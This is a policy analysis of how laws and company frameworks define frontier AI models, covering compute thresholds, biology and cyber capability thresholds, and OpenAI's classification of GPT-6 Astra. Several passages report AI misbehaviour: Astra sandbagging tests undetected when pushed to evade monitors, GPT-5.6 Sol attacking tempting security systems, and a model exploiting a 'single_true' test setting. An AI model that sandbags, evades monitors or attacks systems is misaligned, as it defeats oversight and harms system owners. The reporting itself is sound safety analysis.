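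The exemptions do not fully answer the objection. Under AB 1, some duties would still apply to every frontier developer, and a lower compute threshold would extend them to companies that have none today. Those duties should cost little if they resemble SB 53's current duties for small developers. But in the announcement, the governor also called for independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. If legislators required that of every company above 10^25 FLOP, whatever its size, Sacks would have a strong case.

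Exempting small companies also carries a safety risk. A small company might train a dangerous model, perhaps by finding a better algorithm, and the strictest rules would not apply to it. That risk grows as capable models become cheaper to train. For now, most models near the frontier come from companies that are large by any measure, so a size exemption reduces safety much less than a compute threshold that excludes those companies' models.

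In any case, the lower figure would not work for long. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability threefold each year, training a model as capable as one that now takes 10^26 FLOP could take less than 10^25 in about two years. If the reduction were tenfold a year, this would happen in one year. A new threshold that takes legislators a year to negotiate may be nearly out of date when it takes effect.

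### When a crude filter is good enough

Heim and Koessler defended compute as a crude first filter, to be followed by a closer test. Ansari similarly calls thresholds a useful pre-screen but not enough to regulate models on their own. The AI researcher Sara Hooker is more critical. According to Ansari's summary, she argues that the relationship between training compute and risk is not stable, and that more compute does not always mean more risk.

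The closer test never reaches a dangerous model that the filter left out. That argues for a low threshold, provided the test is cheap.

Suppose 200 new models a year exceed 10^25 FLOP and 60 of them exceed 10^26. Suppose also that ten of the 200 are dangerous, including six of the 60. Lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 would then mean testing 140 more models to find four more dangerous ones, or 35 models for each one found. If a first round of tests costs $50,000 per model, finding each additional dangerous model costs $1.75 million, far less than the damage a serious cyberattack can do. If every covered model must have a $5 million audit, the figure rises to $175 million, and Sacks's complaint about the burden looks much more reasonable.

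The argument for tolerating a crude filter therefore suits the EU's law, which has procedures for contesting the label and adding models. It doesn't really apply to SB 53, which has neither procedure and whose threshold defines a frontier model rather than filtering for one. McCandlish similarly wants regulators to consider a model's capabilities as well as the size of its training run, and how fast AI is accelerating research.

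The closer test also has to be rigorous. Anthropic's draft of a federal bill, which leaked in October, would require outside evaluators to assess companies for catastrophic risk. But *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) explains that the evaluators could certify themselves and would not have to meet any set standards. Charlie Bullock, of the legal research group LawAI, expects that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The Commerce Department could block a dangerous model only by persuading a federal court, which would not have to defer to the department or the evaluators. A dangerous model might therefore pass an easy audit and reach the public even if the filter worked perfectly.

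The draft would also override state laws on frontier AI, so a state could not apply a stricter threshold to a model that fell below the federal one. After critics attacked the draft, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the company would revise the language on state laws and suggested that later proposals would deal with some of the other problems.

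## How do developers decide which of their models need frontier safeguards?

Developers do most of the close testing of frontier models, under safety frameworks they write themselves. California requires large developers to publish such a framework. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks companies that sign it to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. In both cases, the company sets its own thresholds.

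### From screening to safeguards

Under a typical framework, a company picks out the models that need examining, tests them for dangerous abilities, compares the results with its thresholds, and applies the safeguards attached to any threshold a model has reached. For example, it might screen new models with general benchmarks, give the strongest ones virology tests, and conclude that one model could help a novice make a pathogen. It would then release that model only with filters that block such help and better protection against theft.

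METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025) compared the frameworks of twelve companies and found capability thresholds in nine. Nine also set conditions for withholding a model, and eight set conditions for halting development. Only seven included plans to draw out a model's full abilities during tests, for instance by giving it good tools and removing its tendency to refuse.

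### Which models a company examines

Developers differ most in the first step. The table lists the rules in METR's comparison and the newer ones that Microsoft and Anthropic adopted in 2026.

| Company | What leads to an examination | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A frontier model it plans to release; an agent that substantially extends the frontier, even if only staff use it; an update or distilled model with unexpectedly large gains | In force in December 2025 |
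| Google DeepMind | The first outside release of a new frontier model; later versions with meaningful new abilities or materially better performance | In force in December 2025 |
| Amazon | New frontier models, during training and before release; released models before major updates | In force in December 2025 |
| Meta | An early saved version of a frontier model, with further tests if it does well enough | In force in December 2025 |
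| Naver | Every three months, or sooner if performance rises sixfold | In force in December 2025 |
| Magic | A score above 50% on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark | In force in December 2025 |
| Microsoft, 2025 | Its "most advanced" models | Replaced in February 2026 |
| Microsoft, 2026 | Models covered by frontier AI laws; models it fine-tunes with more than a third of the original's compute | In force |
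| Anthropic, from October 2024 | A fourfold gain in effective compute, or six months of accumulated improvements after training | Replaced in February 2026 |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | A released model "significantly more capable" than any whose risks it has publicly analysed; internal models that pose significantly greater risks | In force |

Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. If a developer doubled its training compute and its algorithms became twice as efficient, effective compute would rise fourfold. Anthropic compared each model with the last one that had undergone a full assessment, not with the last one released, so several small gains would eventually add up and trigger a new assessment. It added the six-month limit because it could not measure how much fine-tuning and better tools had contributed.

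The current rule, in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), refers to a "significantly" more capable model and gives no number. An outsider with the right data could have disputed whether a gain was fourfold, but would find it much harder to dispute whether one is significant. Anthropic partly makes up for this by publishing a report every three to six months on the risks of all its released models. The rule also compares a model only with Anthropic's own. Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 5 did not advance the company's frontier, because its Opus and Mythos models were better, though it still tested Sonnet 5 for dangerous abilities. A model as capable as Sonnet 5 could be the best a smaller developer had made.

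Microsoft changed its rule in the other direction, from a judgement to a legal test. The first version of its *Frontier Governance Framework* applied a set of general benchmarks to the company's most advanced models. The revised *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) requires this screening for any model that falls under frontier rules such as those of the EU, California or New York. It also uses the EU's one-third rule for fine-tuning. If Microsoft fine-tunes another company's model and does not know how much compute went into it, the limit on fine-tuning compute is a third of 10^25 FLOP.

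Microsoft's screening covers six general skills, including scientific reasoning, software engineering and tool use. It uses only benchmarks on which the best models typically score below 70%, which avoids the saturation problem as long as such benchmarks exist. A model that shows "frontier capabilities" then gets deeper tests for specific dangers. Microsoft considers general benchmarks the most useful early warning for now, but it plans to move towards testing directly for dangerous abilities. Direct tests would help identify a model that is unusually good at biology but ordinary at everything else.

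Magic's trigger is easier to apply than any of these. The company, a start-up that builds coding models, had not yet trained a frontier model when it wrote the rule. If one of its models scored above 50% on a coding benchmark, Magic would have to set up a full system of dangerous-capability tests, and it would halt development if those tests were not ready. This saves a small company from building expensive tests too early, but a coding score is a poor indicator of a model's biological skill.

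G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, saves effort by relying on evaluations of other developers' models. If its model scores lower on relevant benchmarks than an outside model that evaluators found to be definitely below a threshold, G42 presumes its own model is below that threshold too. This presumption is unreliable if the evaluators were wrong or the benchmarks don't measure the relevant skill.

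### Where companies set biology and cyber thresholds

Most biology thresholds distinguish between helping people with little training to make known weapons and helping experts to create new ones.

| Company | Known weapons | New weapons |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High: meaningful help for a novice with a basic technical background | Critical: an expert could develop a highly dangerous new threat, or the model could do all the engineering itself with suitable equipment |
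| Anthropic, July 2026 | Significant help for people with basic technical backgrounds | The model can stand in for the few specialists whose expertise is now the main barrier |
| Microsoft | High: meaningful help for someone with, say, a science degree. Critical: much lower barriers for a low-skilled person | High: meaningful help for an expert. Critical: the same for a highly dangerous new threat |
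| Amazon | A non-expert could reliably produce and use a weapon | No separate threshold |

How much a model helps someone make a weapon depends on the baseline. Suppose a novice has a 2% chance of making one with the tools of 2021, a 6% chance with the chatbots already on the market, and a 7% chance with a new model. The new model more than triples the risk compared with 2021, but adds one percentage point compared with today's market.

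OpenAI measures its High threshold against the tools of 2021, while Amazon compares a model with other publicly available research and tools. Meta asks whether a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe. A current baseline is a better guide to what one release would change, but it could let several companies each add a little risk without any crossing a threshold. A fixed baseline prevents this, although it could require safeguards on a model that adds almost nothing to what people can already get.

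xAI used a different kind of threshold in 2025. It would release a model if the model answered fewer than one in twenty restricted questions about biology and chemistry. This measures how often a model refuses, so a model that knew how to make a pathogen could pass.

Cyber thresholds differ more between developers. One of Magic's conditions was that the model cut a malicious expert's cost of finding a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the software's makers, at least tenfold. OpenAI's High threshold covers models that automate attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or that automate finding and exploiting useful flaws.

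Neither Anthropic's May 2025 policy nor its July 2026 policy sets a cyber threshold. In 2025 the company listed cyber operations as an ability that needed more study, partly because the same skills help defenders. It still restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of its cyber skills. A company can therefore act without a threshold, but outsiders then have no stated standard for judging its next decision.

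### How OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had reached that conclusion the night before, after several days of tests and expert assessments, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A model meets the Critical threshold if it can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI had rated its earlier models no higher than High.

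OpenAI added safeguards to Astra because it could not rule out that the model had the ability. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the tests that followed. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write exploits for known flaws. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws that were disclosed only between June and August. All were in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra ran its own code far more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and wrote much less text to do it. It also found and used two zero-days that were not part of the test.

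Experts then tested Astra on a well-protected browser and operating system. In the browser, it combined several previously unknown flaws so that opening a web page let it run commands on the computer itself. In the operating system, it found a way for an ordinary user to take full control. On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold.

These examples come from a handful of systems, but the threshold refers to "many", so OpenAI had to use judgement in deciding that the model met it. The Critical label brought delay and extra cost, which gave OpenAI a strong commercial reason to decide otherwise. That makes its conclusion more believable than a finding that the model was safe would have been.

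The safeguards are harder to assess. OpenAI's framework had not set out in advance which safeguards a Critical model needed, but it required the company to halt further development until it had specified suitable ones. OpenAI therefore had to write the standard, build the safeguards and decide that they were good enough. It released Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after its first warning.

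For internal use, the company encrypted saved copies of the model, set up monitors that can alert staff to stop its work, and required new versions to pass alignment tests before they were used. Outside the company, only a small group of testers initially had access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities. In tests with prompts designed to get around its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for Sol. Other filters were meant to catch the requests Astra did not refuse.

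OpenAI had also paused some frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, in response to the Hugging Face hack. The hack did not involve Astra, so the pause should not count as evidence that the threshold worked.

### What the biology tests showed

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rates the model High in biology and chemistry. OpenAI's four tests for this threshold use questions about laboratory work, especially practical problems that people usually learn to solve by experience, because evaluators can't ask novices to make a pathogen the way they can let a model attack real software in a sealed environment.

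| Test | Questions | Threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology problems, some with images | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published procedures | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Knowledge that comes from experience | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished procedures | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Three of the thresholds are roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. The threshold for the 60-question test is the score from giving the experts' most common answer to each question.

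OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers because a model may be able to answer questions it has been trained to refuse. On the 60-question test, Astra's scores correspond to 38 correct answers and 16 refusals. If it could have answered half of those 16 correctly, it would have scored 77%, just below the threshold. The adjusted score is therefore an upper limit on the share of questions the model could answer correctly, rather than an estimate of that share.

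Astra passed three of the four tests, although OpenAI suspects two of those three are now too easy to be informative. As a precaution, OpenAI treated the model as High, and it said further laboratory studies with people might change that conclusion.

For the Critical threshold, OpenAI used four harder tests, three of them new and based on unpublished experiments. In one, the model had to predict how well different bat coronaviruses could enter the cells of other mammals. Astra scored at most 0.45, below the threshold of 0.75. It also fell short on the other three tests. OpenAI based the thresholds for the new tests partly on a survey of 14 experts and admits that it had difficulty setting them.

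The coronavirus test shows how indirect this evidence is. It used existing viral proteins in particles that could not reproduce, and predicting how they behave falls short of designing a dangerous virus. A working exploit is much more direct proof of cyber ability, which probably helps explain why OpenAI could judge Astra's cyber skills more firmly than its biology skills.

### Why a low score may understate a model

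OpenAI calls its results a lower bound on what a model can do, because people may later find ways to improve its performance. A model can also score lower for reasons unrelated to ability. In a test that OpenAI is now retiring, the model had to pick the one protein out of five that bound to a target. Astra scored 0%, although random guessing should have given about 20%, so its score may reflect how it answered more than what it knew.

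The same test also had the opposite flaw. OpenAI did not tell the model that only one protein was correct, but some earlier versions inferred this from a setting in the test environment whose name contained "single_true".

Deliberate underperformance, known as sandbagging, is a more serious problem. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could sandbag tests without detection. OpenAI saw evasion mostly when it had asked the model to evade, so this is not evidence that Astra hid any ability in the tests above. But a company that relies on low scores has to show that the model did not underperform deliberately.

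Evaluators can also miss some of a model's abilities when they rush. In a 2024 review posted on its policy page, Anthropic (2026) admitted that some of its tests had omitted basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It had also finished one round of tests three days late. Anthropic thought the effect on safety was minimal, but it found that its commitment to test every three months encouraged rushed work, so it extended the interval to six months.

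### Models in use before release

Companies have different rules for unreleased models. Google DeepMind requires a risk assessment for the first external release, though it also carries out parts of the assessment during development. OpenAI's rule explicitly covers some agents that only its staff use. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models it has already analysed.

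The Hugging Face hack happened during a test of cyber ability, so a check just before release would have come too late to prevent it. Testing a dangerous model requires its own safeguards, which evaluators may have to choose before they know how capable the model is.

OpenAI later recreated part of the situation by giving models very hard tasks alongside security systems that were tempting targets. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack those systems in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. This result is encouraging, but OpenAI designed the tests after the incident, when it knew what to look for.

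### Thresholds that changed as models approached them

Anthropic has revised its policy eight times since September 2023, and several changes came when a model was close to the threshold or safeguard being changed. In May 2025, the month it first applied its stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4, it stopped requiring those safeguards to protect the model from theft by sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that the main biological danger came from large numbers of people getting around the model's filters, and that the few employees able to steal a model added little to that danger.

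On 10 February 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for doing an entry-level researcher's job, but that ruling this out was becoming hard and depended on more subjective assessments than it liked. Two weeks later it rewrote the policy. The July 2026 version has no entry-level threshold for AI research, only a much higher one, which AI would not meet merely by keeping progress from slowing down. Anthropic concedes that this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

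Anthropic's most awkward change was to its biology threshold. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) set the upper threshold at substantially helping the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. On 26 May 2026, Anthropic revised its threshold for new weapons to require that a model replace scarce specialists, of whom there might be a few hundred in the world. Two weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 concluded that the model fell short of the new threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". Anthropic also thought that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

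Under the 2025 wording, it would have been harder to argue that Mythos 5 fell below the threshold. Anthropic said it changed the wording to match the threshold more closely to the threat, which is plausible. If weapons programmes fail because they can't recruit the right specialists, a model that only speeds up other people's work is less dangerous than one that replaces those specialists. A company also learns most about a threshold when it first has to apply it. Still, the timing gives outsiders a good reason to ask for the old and new thresholds to be applied side by side, even though it does not prove bad faith.

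Anthropic reached the same verdict on Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, again with some uncertainty, and kept the same biological safeguards for the version it released widely. MCNAIR's outside assessment, *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, points out that this judgement depended heavily on tests that people had to run. MCNAIR knew of no automated test for the threshold newer than one from May. Trials with people can measure practical help better than a quiz can, but they are slow, and few outsiders can repeat them.

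### The promise to pause

The February 2026 rewrite also changed what Anthropic promised to do about a dangerous model. In the 2025 policy, Anthropic committed not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It commits Anthropic to delay a model that crosses the AI research threshold only in certain cases, such as when Anthropic has a clear lead or its competitors all have strong safeguards, though the company may still pause at other times.

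Anthropic (2026) says it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy mainly because a pause by one careful company could leave the least careful ones to set the pace of development. It also presented the rewrite as a way to make its decisions more transparent. Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had broken promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions.

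The argument about competitors has some merit, since a pause that only changes who builds the model first may not make anyone safer. But every leading company can make the same argument. If they all accept it, the public will learn from their thresholds when a model has become dangerous, but the companies will still be able to release it.

### Who should judge the results

The practical case for having developers run the tests themselves is strong. They have the unreleased model, versions of it that do not refuse harmful requests, and records of how they trained it. Good tests also change quickly. In 2024 Anthropic stopped fixing its tests in advance because predefined tests could miss new risks or be stricter than the threshold required. Giving more people access to a model that can break into computers also creates risks.

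This doesn't mean the developer should also have the final say. At OpenAI, an internal safety group makes a recommendation, but the chief executive or a delegate decides. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the official responsible for the policy approve the risk reports. All of these people work for companies that lose money when a release is late.

*Frontier AI Auditing* argues that outsiders can judge AI companies independently even when the information involved is confidential. Companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers under strict contracts. The paper says AI auditors should get similar access, choose their own measures instead of checking only the company's, and examine internal use as well as released products.

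Anthropic lets outsiders review some of its risk reports, and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, can request a review. But Anthropic's policy requires a review only if a model crosses the AI research threshold and the company has removed important information from the public report. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* calls the first condition "a very high bar". A model could cross either biology threshold without triggering a required review.

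Outside review has limits too. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four levels of assurance, and auditors could rule out serious deception by the developer only at the highest level. The top two levels are not yet feasible, so even a well-run audit would have to take some of the developer's evidence on trust.

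## How can a definition stay meaningful as the field moves?

*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), uses US export controls on supercomputers to show how quickly a technical definition can go out of date. In the 1990s, the controls defined a supercomputer by how many millions of theoretical operations it could perform per second. Ordinary commercial machines soon passed the limit, and the Clinton administration had to revise it repeatedly to avoid hurting American manufacturers. The measure itself eventually became obsolete, and for several years the controls barely worked.

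A training compute threshold can fail because the number is out of date or because compute no longer indicates how capable a model is. Updating the number does not solve the second problem.

### An annual review

SB 53 defines "frontier model" using a fixed numerical threshold, but it requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to change the law's definitions. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, the purpose is for the term to apply to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development".

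The department must follow any federal definition that suits SB 53's purposes. It must also consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will apply to it, how complicated the test is, and whether outsiders can check the answer. No available measure does well on all three. Training compute is known early but is hard for outsiders to check, while benchmark results are easy to check but aren't available until after training.

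The department can only make recommendations, so the threshold stays at 10^26 FLOP until the legislature passes a bill to change it. An earlier version of the law gave the attorney general rule-making power, but legislators replaced that power with the annual report, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The vetoed SB 1047 would have required a state agency to issue updated regulations every year, subject to a board's approval.

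An annual review is also slow. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page lists 1 June 2026 as the deadline for public comments. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack in July, and Anthropic revealed in December that most of its 2026 models had used no more than 10^26 FLOP. Both disclosures came too late for commenters to address, though the department can still take them into account. If its first recommendations became law in January 2028, the comments would be 19 months old. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability threefold each year, a threshold that was right when comments closed would by then be nearly six times too high.

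Legislators can propose changes to the definition without waiting for the review. Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, which would lower the threshold to 10^25, less than four weeks before the department's first report was due. The review is still useful because it requires officials to reconsider the definition even in years without a scandal.

### Letting regulators change the threshold

Under Article 51(3) of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can amend the 10^25 threshold or add benchmarks and other indicators as algorithms and hardware improve. It does this through a delegated act, which changes part of a law without reopening the rest. Adding benchmarks could help even if compute stopped being a useful measure. Maldonado contrasts the Commission's power with SB 53, which requires only a yearly reassessment.

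A regulator with such a power might not use it, however. The EU's figure was still 10^25 in December 2026, although training runs had grown enormously since legislators chose it. Raising it would release some developers from their duties, and lowering it would bring in smaller companies, so either change would meet opposition.

American agencies can usually change a regulation faster than Congress can change a law, but reaching a final rule still takes them from several months to several years. An agency normally publishes a proposal, invites comments and responds to them before it publishes the final rule. White House review of economically significant rules typically adds several more months. The final rule takes effect 30 to 60 days after publication.

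Agencies can skip some of these steps for "good cause". In October 2023, for example, the Commerce Department waived the usual 30-day wait for a rule restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China. Congress can also set a deadline or shorten the comment period. This saves time, but agencies rely on comments to learn when a new definition accidentally covers groups such as universities.

### What Congress can leave to an agency

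Recent Supreme Court decisions have made it riskier for a federal agency to define a term that Congress left vague. Courts used to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous law. In 2024, *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* ended that practice, and a court now follows the agency's interpretation only if it finds the reasoning persuasive.

*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* illustrates the change with a dispute over small electric motors. In 2010 the Department of Energy decided that a "small" motor could have up to three horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that anything above one horsepower was too powerful to be small. The court accepted the department's definition because the law was ambiguous and the definition was reasonable. Today a court could decide for itself which definition fits the law better. "Frontier model" is much vaguer than "small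 electric motor", and far more money depends on its definition.

Congress can avoid this problem by explicitly authorising an agency to define the term and update the definition. But if it authorises the agency only to choose an amount of compute, the agency cannot switch to benchmarks when compute stops working. If it lets the agency use any criteria it likes, opponents can challenge the breadth of that power under two other doctrines:

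- **Nondelegation:** Congress may not give away its power to make laws. At present a law needs only an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency, which is easy to supply. The Supreme Court has struck down laws on this ground only twice, both times in 1935, but it may adopt a stricter test.
- **Major questions:** An agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political significance. The Supreme Court first named this doctrine in a 2022 case about power plants.

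The LawAI paper describes a hypothetical law that lets the Commerce Department set and update the technical conditions for a frontier model. The department starts with a compute threshold. Ten years later, a new kind of system reaches the frontier with little training compute, so the department adds a capability test. A court hostile to regulation might rule that Congress had never clearly approved such an expansion.

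The paper appeared in September 2024, and by the end of 2026, far sooner than ten years, Anthropic had released frontier models trained with less compute than the American threshold. A federal law written now should therefore name capability tests among the methods the agency may use, even if the agency begins with compute. These doctrines limit Congress and federal agencies, so they do not stop California from giving such powers to its own officials.

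### Why a company must know where it stands

An unclear legal definition does harm even if nobody goes to court, because some companies will pay for precautions the law does not require and others will break it by accident. ARI (2026), an advocacy group, wrote in August that the Trump administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". A developer that does not know the criteria cannot plan for the decision or show that officials got it wrong.

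A company may also need to know early whether the definition covers it, because some duties apply during training, such as protecting the model from theft and testing partly trained versions. If those duties depended only on the finished model's test scores, the developer would find out too late to comply. A definition based on capabilities works better for duties that apply at release, because the developer can test the finished model first.

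Compute thresholds classify models early, but the classification is useful only while compute predicts capability. Caputo (2025) warned that rules built on scaling laws would work less well if pre-training stopped driving progress.

Capability definitions also create a bad incentive. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) points out that if a law applies only once a developer finds a dangerous ability, the developer has a reason not to look for one. Heim and Koessler's two-step approach avoids this problem because it uses compute to determine which models the developer must test.

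### Capability tests from a technical agency

Maldonado wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation write a definition based on dangerous capabilities. The office would consult companies and update the definition as the technology advanced. It might, for instance, publish cyber and biology tests every year, with a pass mark for each. A model that reached any pass mark would count as frontier, however little compute it had used.

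This approach could include the distilled models that compute thresholds miss, and it would exclude large but mediocre models. But the agency would have to keep replacing tests as models mastered them. It would also have to decide how much to publish, because developers could train on published questions but couldn't tell whether their models qualified if everything were secret. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the pass marks and some sample questions while keeping the real questions confidential.

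California nearly adopted a fixed capability test in 2024. The version of SB 1047 that the state senate passed in May covered any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. It also covered any model trained with enough compute that it could reasonably be expected to perform as well on common benchmarks as a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP in 2024. The bill's drafters wanted the law to keep working as algorithms improved, and this test would have brought more models into the class over time. The final version replaced it with the $100 million cost condition, which would have removed models from the class.

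The capability test was hard to apply because officials would have had to compare new models with one that nobody had released. According to the LawAI paper, the most capable models of the time had used at most 5 × 10^25 FLOP. A better version would name an existing model and give its scores on a specified set of tests.

The agency would also need people to run the tests. California has recently passed two laws that could help. According to the Governor of California, SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI models for safety, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. Both laws should make it easier to enforce a definition that depends on test results, though neither specifies which models need testing.

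### Rules for companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would mostly regulate the companies that build AI models instead of trying to define which models to regulate. In their paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, they suggest that a law could apply to any developer that spent more than a set amount, such as $1 billion, on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They estimated that five to ten American companies were developing frontier systems.

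Supporters of defining the frontier by company argue that the leading companies change more slowly than the leading models, so legislators would need to update the definition less often. A company also knows its budget before it starts training.

Some supporters of regulating AI companies rather than individual models compare the companies with banks rather than drug manufacturers. Regulators approve drugs one by one, because what a manufacturer does after a drug leaves the factory rarely makes that drug more dangerous. A bank can make a safe product risky overnight by managing its business badly, so regulators supervise the bank. Some risks at an AI company are also not tied to any particular model. For example, a foreign government might steal an algorithm, or an employee might sabotage the systems that monitor the company's AI agents.

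Under a company-based law, nobody has to decide when an updated model becomes a new one. A company could instead report at regular intervals on any major new abilities it had found in the models it was training, storing or using. The law would also apply to everything the company does, including using a much better design discovered by a large model to train a small model below the compute threshold. A law based on models has to specify whether that small model counts, a question that will become more common as AI does more research.

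Ball and Ramakrishnan consider the objection that a company might divide its research among several subsidiaries to keep each below $1 billion. They reply that banking, labour and bankruptcy law already have ways to treat connected companies as one, and that with so few companies at the frontier, this would be obvious. That seems right, and SB 53 already combines the revenue of a developer and its affiliates.

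Their other, more serious objection is that a smaller company might build a dangerous model that is well behind the frontier. If the cost of developing a given ability fell threefold each year, an ability that costs $1 billion to develop now would cost about $37 million in three years. A $1 billion threshold would then still cover the leading companies, but not most of the companies that could develop that ability.

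Their sample law also has some of the difficulty of defining a frontier model. It counts spending on models meant to handle a wide range of intellectual tasks about as well as a typical person, or better. As with AB 1's spending test, a company close to the limit could dispute which projects belong in the total.

A law can also combine the two approaches. For example, it could apply to any company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, and regulate the company's security and internal decisions as well as that model. Ball and Ramakrishnan think this could be a sensible intermediate step, but a company that built excellent models with less compute would still fall outside the law. AB 1 and SB 27 both combine compute with research spending.

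Federal proposals have also moved towards regulating companies. The FRONTIER Act, which two members of Congress introduced in July 2026, would base a developer's duties on its size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). An article in Lawfare discusses a self-regulatory body whose rules would bind every frontier developer, with appeals to a government supervisor and then to the federal courts. Such a body would still need a rule for deciding which developers had to join.

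### Dangerous models that fall behind

A relative definition needs no review, delegated act or vote, because the standard rises whenever someone releases a better model. But it also removes models from the class for reasons unrelated to their safety.

Suppose a company releases one of the world's best models in January 2027, and the model can guide a novice through making a pathogen. By mid-2028, the best models are more than a year ahead of it. If a rule covers only models within a year of the best, this one is no longer a frontier model, and its developer no longer has to protect it from theft or report incidents. But it can still guide the novice, and it may be more dangerous than before because running it is cheaper and more people know how to get around its safeguards.

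The EU's law has a milder version of this problem. A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP remains subject to the presumption after other models overtake it, but a model the Commission designated individually could lose the label if it falls behind.

Defenders of relative definitions can reply that relative and fixed thresholds serve different purposes. Regulators can use a relative threshold to decide where to look for abilities that nobody has seen before, and a fixed one to keep safeguards on models with a known dangerous ability. The pathogen model would no longer need months of open-ended testing in 2028, but it would keep its biological safeguards until better defences, such as vaccines or controls on DNA orders, made its help much less dangerous. Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, support the general principle that different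 AI risks call for different policies, each with its own test for what it covers.

I find no flaw in that reply as a matter of design, but it depends on somebody actually writing the fixed rule.

*California SB 53* (2025) contains no such rule. In it, the legislature acknowledged that models behind the frontier, or from smaller companies, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that new legislation may then be needed. Companies' own frameworks do set fixed capability thresholds, but a company can rewrite them.

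American chemicals law offers another way to decide when a model should leave the frontier class. The Toxic Substances Control Act restricts the manufacture of any "new" chemical, meaning one that is not on a list kept by the Environmental Protection Agency. The LawAI paper considers a similar distinction for AI, under which a model would stay in the class until regulators understood its abilities and risks, regardless of what competitors released. Deciding when regulators understand a model well enough would be difficult, and a model with well-understood dangers would still need other rules after it left.

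Fixed rules become harder to enforce as dangerous abilities spread. Ball and Ramakrishnan say they have no very good answer if many models behind the frontier could help people make biological weapons. Strict limits on owning or using such models would threaten personal liberty, and might not work without close international cooperation. They are more confident about investing heavily in defending critical infrastructure, partly by using frontier models.

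### Three invented models under four rules

The following example applies four rules to three general-purpose language models available in both California and the EU. The rules are the EU's presumption, SB 53, AB 1 and one that covers any model within a year of the best on general benchmarks.

- **The record-setter** used 6 × 10^25 FLOP and has the best benchmark scores in the world. Its developer has $5 billion in revenue, spends $3 billion a year on frontier research and has never trained a model above 10^26 FLOP.
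- **The mediocre model** used 2 × 10^26 FLOP but is two years behind the best. It belongs to a start-up with $20 million in revenue that spends $150 million a year on frontier research.
- **The distilled model** used 10^24 FLOP and is six months behind the best. Its developer is a small company that spends $5 million a year on research and has no other models.

The example assumes that AB 1 passes as its sponsor describes it, counts compute as SB 53 does, and has no special clause for distilled models.

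| Rule | Record-setter | Mediocre model | Distilled model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU presumption, above 10^25 FLOP | Yes | Yes, but the start-up can contest it | No, though the Commission could designate it |
| SB 53, above 10^26 FLOP | No | Yes, with the lighter duties | No |
| AB 1, 10^25 FLOP | Yes, with the strongest duties | Yes, with the strongest duties | No |
| Within a year of the best | Yes | No | Yes |

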